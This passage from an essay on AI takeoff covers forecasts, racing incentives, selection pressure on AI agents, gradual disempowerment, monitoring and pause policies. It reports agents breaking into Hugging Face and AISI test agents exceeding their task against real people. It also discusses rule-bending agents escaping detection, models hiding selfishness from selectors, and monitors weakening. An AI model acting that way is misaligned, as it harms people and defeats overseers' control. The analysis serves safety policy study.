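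The survey also asked directly about the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that one group read the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of the 299 who answered, 9 per cent thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, another 20 per cent thought it likely, and the other 71 per cent gave it about an even chance or less. The 29 per cent who thought it likely or quite likely are a minority, but a considerable one for such an extreme claim.

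In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level AI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. These estimates imply a much slower transition than any of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Interviews help to explain the division. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with good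 research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate.

One interviewee from a company said that insiders had seen AI pass one supposed limit after another. Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, which need to impress investors, while academics risk ridicule for discussing an explosion at all. Neither group is therefore neutral, and the sample can't show how common each view is, because 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

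### The panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project. In April and May 2026, the institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

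Those dates are based on the assumption that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists gave this a median probability of 80 per cent, so someone who gave that probability and the median date thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050. The experts' answers also cover a wide range, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

The panel's forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be. A panelist who answers 2050 might expect superintelligence a week later or never. The definition of AGI also sets a late milestone, because AI might automate AI research long before it can outperform good lawyers, accountants and therapists at an acceptable price. A takeoff could then begin well before the panel's AGI arrives, and could lead to its arrival.

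The panel has been too cautious about some near-term progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger underestimate. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although a reader noted that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

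### Old dates and recent predictions

In 1993 Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge also gave a range of dates that people could check, 2005 to 2030. Superhuman AI did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. The range covers 25 years, which makes the prediction fairly easy to meet. Vinge also predicted that the transition would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, which an arrival date alone cannot confirm.

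Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he later predicted the Singularity for 2045. That sixteen-year gap would be a much slower transition than most current models imply. Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, then changed the date to 2040. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028.

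The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasters did surprisingly well compared with their contemporaries. Recent progress makes a date in the late 2020s look far more plausible than it did in 2001. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and Legg's and Kurzweil's dates are still to come. People also remember the early forecasts that now look accurate. Good's prediction for the twentieth century rested on much the same reasoning but was wrong.

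*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, which its creators graded in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and in the August update.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents work increasingly like employees in 2025 | Broadly correct | On time |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
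| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Late |
| 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Best score was 74.5 per cent | Late |
| Leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | Lead of 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Late or wrong |

In February the project estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In August it estimated 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures used. That is a good record for such a specific forecast, though its creators chose the measures and did the grading. Their biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hardly affects how fast the technology improves.

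The project also calculated that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that takeoff would slow in the same proportion as the years before it, which nothing in the record supports. Progress before takeoff depends on people, chips and money, whereas the length of takeoff depends on speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times, which nobody has observed. The scenario predicted a speed-up of only 1.9 times for the end of 2026, and Anthropic said in August that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

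Kokotajlo and Lifland's good record before takeoff still shows that they understand what drives coding ability and revenue, so their date for an Automated Coder deserves more weight than one from somebody who expected AI to stall in 2025. The panel's misses also suggest that 2050 may be too late, but only weakly, because test scores often rise faster than usefulness at work. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. In another survey, they expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81.

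Forecasters can disagree completely about takeoff even if they agree about everything that happens before it. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and that disputes over how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs. He doubts his own model's finding that an early takeoff is likely to be fast, because if AI takes decades longer to arrive, enough chips may have accumulated by then to make takeoff extremely fast.

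## How far people steer the transition

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as the technology allows. People could choose to go slower, since no large training run starts until somebody approves and pays for it. But these choices are spread across many companies and governments, and each one's options depend on what the others do. So they may all be making free and sensible decisions while nobody steers the process as a whole.

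### Rivalry

The computer scientist Gregory Rawlins described the problem in *Boarding the Darwinian Bus*, a chapter of his 1996 book *Moths to the Flame*. When one kind of tree grows taller, its neighbours have to grow taller too or live in its shade. At a football match, once the people in front stand up, everyone behind has to stand to see the game.

Rawlins expected military and commercial rivalry to push people into building machine minds. A nuclear submarine could strike most major cities within six to ten minutes, too little time for people to consider all the options, so armed forces hand more routine decisions to computers. When one bank gets a better computer system, competing banks have to get one too or go out of business. He thought this might lead within forty years to machines too complex for anyone to truly understand.

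He exaggerates when he writes that every step forces people to take the next one. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. But those lasers offered a much smaller advantage than advanced AI would, and armies had other weapons that did the same job.

### Two developers who would both rather slow down

A simple game shows how rivalry can produce a race that nobody wants. Companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down, and each rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 4.

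| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together and get 3 points each than race each other and get 1 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

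A penalty would solve this version of the problem but trust wouldn't, because A would race even if it were certain that B was slowing down. Racing is always worth 1 point more than slowing down, so a penalty of more than 1 point is enough if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only one in five, the penalty has to be more than 5 points.

The companies may also be afraid of what they are building. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2 points instead of 4, because an AI system built in a hurry might escape its developer's control. A now prefers to slow down if B does, and to race if B races. If p is the probability that B slows down, A expects 3p points from slowing down and

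2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

points from racing, so it should slow down whenever p is above one half. In this version nobody has to be punished. Each company only needs good enough evidence that the other is slowing down too, which outside inspectors could provide.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also affect what the AI systems are like. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that even if some developers build safe systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete the safe ones. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, their differences affect how widely each one spreads, and new systems resemble their predecessors.

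In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy whatever works. Supervision also weakens, because people stop checking an agent's work to save money after months of finding nothing wrong. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

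How long this would take depends on the number of generations. Imagine that 1 per cent of agents bend the rules, and that this lets them leave 5 per cent more copies each time companies replace their agents. Rule-benders make up half of all agents after

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds.

This would take almost two centuries if companies replaced their agents every two years, but less than two years if they replaced them every week. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could eventually be much shorter than a week.

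### Breeding rather than wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet the three conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders chose the dogs they wanted and often killed the ones that attacked people. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that only survival and reproduction count, but when people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. In this sense AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release.

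By the same arithmetic, if developers find and withdraw 10 per cent of the rule-bending agents in every round, the agents' advantage becomes 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and their share shrinks. Catching just under 5 per cent would hold their share steady. But if bending the rules gave an agent 50 per cent more copies, developers would have to catch a third of the rule-benders every round. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many extra copies an agent gains by bending the rules and how often people notice.

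The comparison with breeding works well for variation, because developers, like breeders, choose the traits they want without controlling every other trait that comes with them. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders who accidentally reactivated a dormant gene and got a poisonous crop.

AI development is less like breeding in how traits are inherited. A new AI model can combine ideas from several companies and from much older systems, whereas a puppy has only two parents. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixing weakens natural selection because separate lines of descent no longer compete as units. Mixing can also spread a fault quickly if many companies copy the same flawed training method.

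How far people steer the transition depends mostly on who selects the AI systems. Developers choose which models to release, but they have to satisfy customers and keep up with rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Critics expected competition to make nuclear power more dangerous, but it has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced.

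Aviation is an encouraging example, but its circumstances were more favourable than AI's. Passengers risk their own lives when they fly, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline. An AI system can harm people who never bought it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Engineers also understand aeroplanes far better than AI developers understand their models, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and regulators had decades to learn from crashes.

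The main weakness of Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding is that breeders can't select against a trait they can't see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They consider an AI system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. Their answer is that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain how it became selfish. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but the system would be just as dangerous, and they admit that their answer would be little consolation.

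Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since armies may want aggressive systems, as some breeders want aggressive dogs. AI could also "go feral" by copying itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral systems would be a grave danger.

AI systems that design their successors are a harder case. Boudry and Friederich argue that these systems would plan ahead, so the selection wouldn't be blind. They are probably right, but humans would no longer be doing the selecting. As AI does more of the research, people could lose control of selection by delegating it, even if no system escapes.

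### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits instead of wages would have less need for productive citizens, and so much less reason to care what its citizens want.

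In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would stay the same. Workers could buy as much as before, but the share of the economy that responded to their spending would fall by nine tenths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI businesses then outbid people for land and energy, so that the same wages no longer cover basic needs.

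Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep the process going. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

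The argument is stronger as an account of incentives than as a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people who lose their wages may still own shares or receive government payments. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the incentives that supported them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Elections, strikes and financial crashes could interrupt a process that takes decades.

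### What people still decide

The people who run AI companies still decide what to research, train and release, and when to stop. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but that the company prioritizes automating AI research and alignment. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, mainly so that nobody would have an incentive to train that reasoning to look acceptable. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding flaws in software.

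People are much less able to specify the values they want a model to have. Pachocki describes two main approaches. In one, an AI judge compares the model's actions with a written set of principles, and the model is rewarded in training for following them. This works well in ordinary situations but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the other, developers train the model on text that encourages good behaviour. Later training on very hard tasks can undo some of this, because the model may learn to bend its principles to reach a goal. Developers also have no theory for predicting how a model will behave in a new situation.

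They can't read everything that the models write either. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Reading the whole output would therefore take

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 160,000 ≈ 60 million people.

Companies have to rely on samples, summaries and other AI systems to oversee their AI. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for this is an unsolved problem. The head of a company can stop any training run, but the warning that would justify stopping it may be in text no person has read.

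### Monitoring is getting harder

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how this kind of oversight might get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that much of this was happening by December. Many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

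Pachocki reports the same trend inside OpenAI, where researchers can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to learn what it is doing. One cause is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes better methods, such as combining written reasoning with measurements from inside the network, will reverse some of the loss. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

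UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that advanced models also often suspect that they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave just as it would anywhere else, but testers can't tell this from the test alone, just as an officer in a marked police car can't tell which drivers would keep to the speed limit with no police in sight. Good results from these tests are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they used to be, even if no model is hiding anything.

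Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks depends on developers noticing unwanted traits. In the earlier example, developers stopped rule-benders from spreading by catching 10 per cent of them. If developers came to catch only 3 per cent, the rule-benders would spread again.

### Promises to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help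 from regulators.

This is the reasoning of the two-developer game. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors have made their models safe and it has not yet matched them. Neither condition covers a close race against rivals who may be careless, which is when a pause would be most needed and would most hurt the company that paused. The AI Futures Project put the leading American company's advantage at two months at most, so a clear lead is unlikely.

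Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons that would apply to laws as well. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable government hackers.

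These are real difficulties, but they also show how little a voluntary promise can guarantee. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy. The policy's main remaining checks are published goals and regular risk reports, which can embarrass the company but can't stop a training run.

In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and gave treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the call is genuine and sees "zero chance" of a slowdown. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would both race and sincerely ask for a joint pause, so Anthropic's continued racing doesn't prove the call insincere. The call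 by itself isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because the company gives up very little by asking for a pause.

OpenAI's position is similar. Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay, he says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

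In November 2026 he made a more specific proposal, which Kaplan describes. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on its models' loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Loss is a convenient measure because companies already track it closely, but here it covers only the first stage of training. A company could stop that stage at the limit, then keep making its model more capable with reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other weaknesses.

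At least one organisation has recently stopped risky work and restarted it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had exceeded their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests live and changed how it designed them. It was ready to resume most of its work by the start of October. But AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it couldn't lose customers to a competitor during the pause.

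### Inspectors and laws

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to control its pace, and prepare society for the results.

Governments could monitor AI development by requiring standard reports from companies and placing independent inspectors inside them, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to take in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

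Voluntary access has limits. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement. Rivalry between developers makes inspection necessary, but it also limits what inspectors can publish. Government inspectors could share such evidence with officials who can act on it, without making it public.

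To control the pace, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could:

- make further development conditional on good monitoring
- limit how much AI abilities may increase in a given period
- prepare ways to pause particular research jobs inside data centres
- require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks

They also want better ways to check that rival countries are keeping to an agreement. Chips may help, because so few companies can make the best ones. A secret improvement to an algorithm would be much harder to detect.

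Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something much stricter. Their bill, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September, has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set clear rules. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

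The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Bostrom's. A system only has to match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify so that it does. Today's best models may already meet this definition, depending on how courts read "broad". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) similarly objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the cause of a fast takeoff more directly, but AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

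### Whether the brakes are fast enough

The table shows how many times software quality would double during several kinds of check in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example. Each doubling is quicker than the last, so the number of doublings depends on when the check begins.

| Check | Time it takes | Doublings, if it begins at the start | Doublings, if it begins after the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
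| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| AISI's pause in its riskiest tests | about 2 months | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shortest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 3 months | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Longest planned gap | 6 months | 1.4 | more than 5 |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to law in force | more than 3 years | more than 9 | more than 5 |

Outside reviewers could keep up in the early months if companies gave them the evidence promptly. Later in the example, software quality would rise by more than half during a 30-day review, so the review would be out of date when it was finished. Ordinary lawmaking would be too slow from the start. Even in the slower case, where each doubling takes longer than the last, software quality would double more than five times in three years.

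Governments can act quickly in an emergency if existing law already gives them the power, as it did when American officials grounded civilian flights within hours on 11 September 2001. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A regulator that already had inspectors in place and the legal authority to stop a training run could act within days. It would still need to recognise the emergency, and the evidence could be as ambiguous as the results of Anthropic's biology tests.

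### What braking costs

Slowing down delays the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, a one-year pause loses about 1 per cent of them. By that simple calculation, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of permanently losing everything by more than about one percentage point. But the calculation treats people as interchangeable, and someone who dies during the pause from a disease that AI would have cured loses much more than 1 per cent.

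A pause can reduce risk if researchers use the time to improve alignment and monitoring, but Pachocki says much of the progress in both has come from the same work that made AI more capable. If only careful developers pause, a less careful one may take the lead. Chips would also accumulate during a pause, so progress could be faster afterwards. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI, but he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

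Rules can also be stricter than the danger justifies. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think excessive safety regulation held back nuclear power, which could have reduced air pollution and climate change.

Any government able to stop AI research could misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow every company except the one it favours. Rules that applied to every developer above the same threshold, and expired unless legislators renewed them, would be harder to abuse. But an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could also concentrate power. A company or government with secret access to far better AI could use it to manipulate officials or overwhelm a rival state. Rivals who feared this might attack first. A leader who wants to seize power also needs fewer people to cooperate once machines do the work of soldiers and civil servants.

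Chan and colleagues therefore want limits on how governments themselves use AI, such as requiring official AI systems to obey the law and giving citizens tools good enough to detect and challenge abuses. They note that such safeguards can take years to establish. A government that waited for an emergency could give itself the power to control AI research long before there were effective checks on that power.
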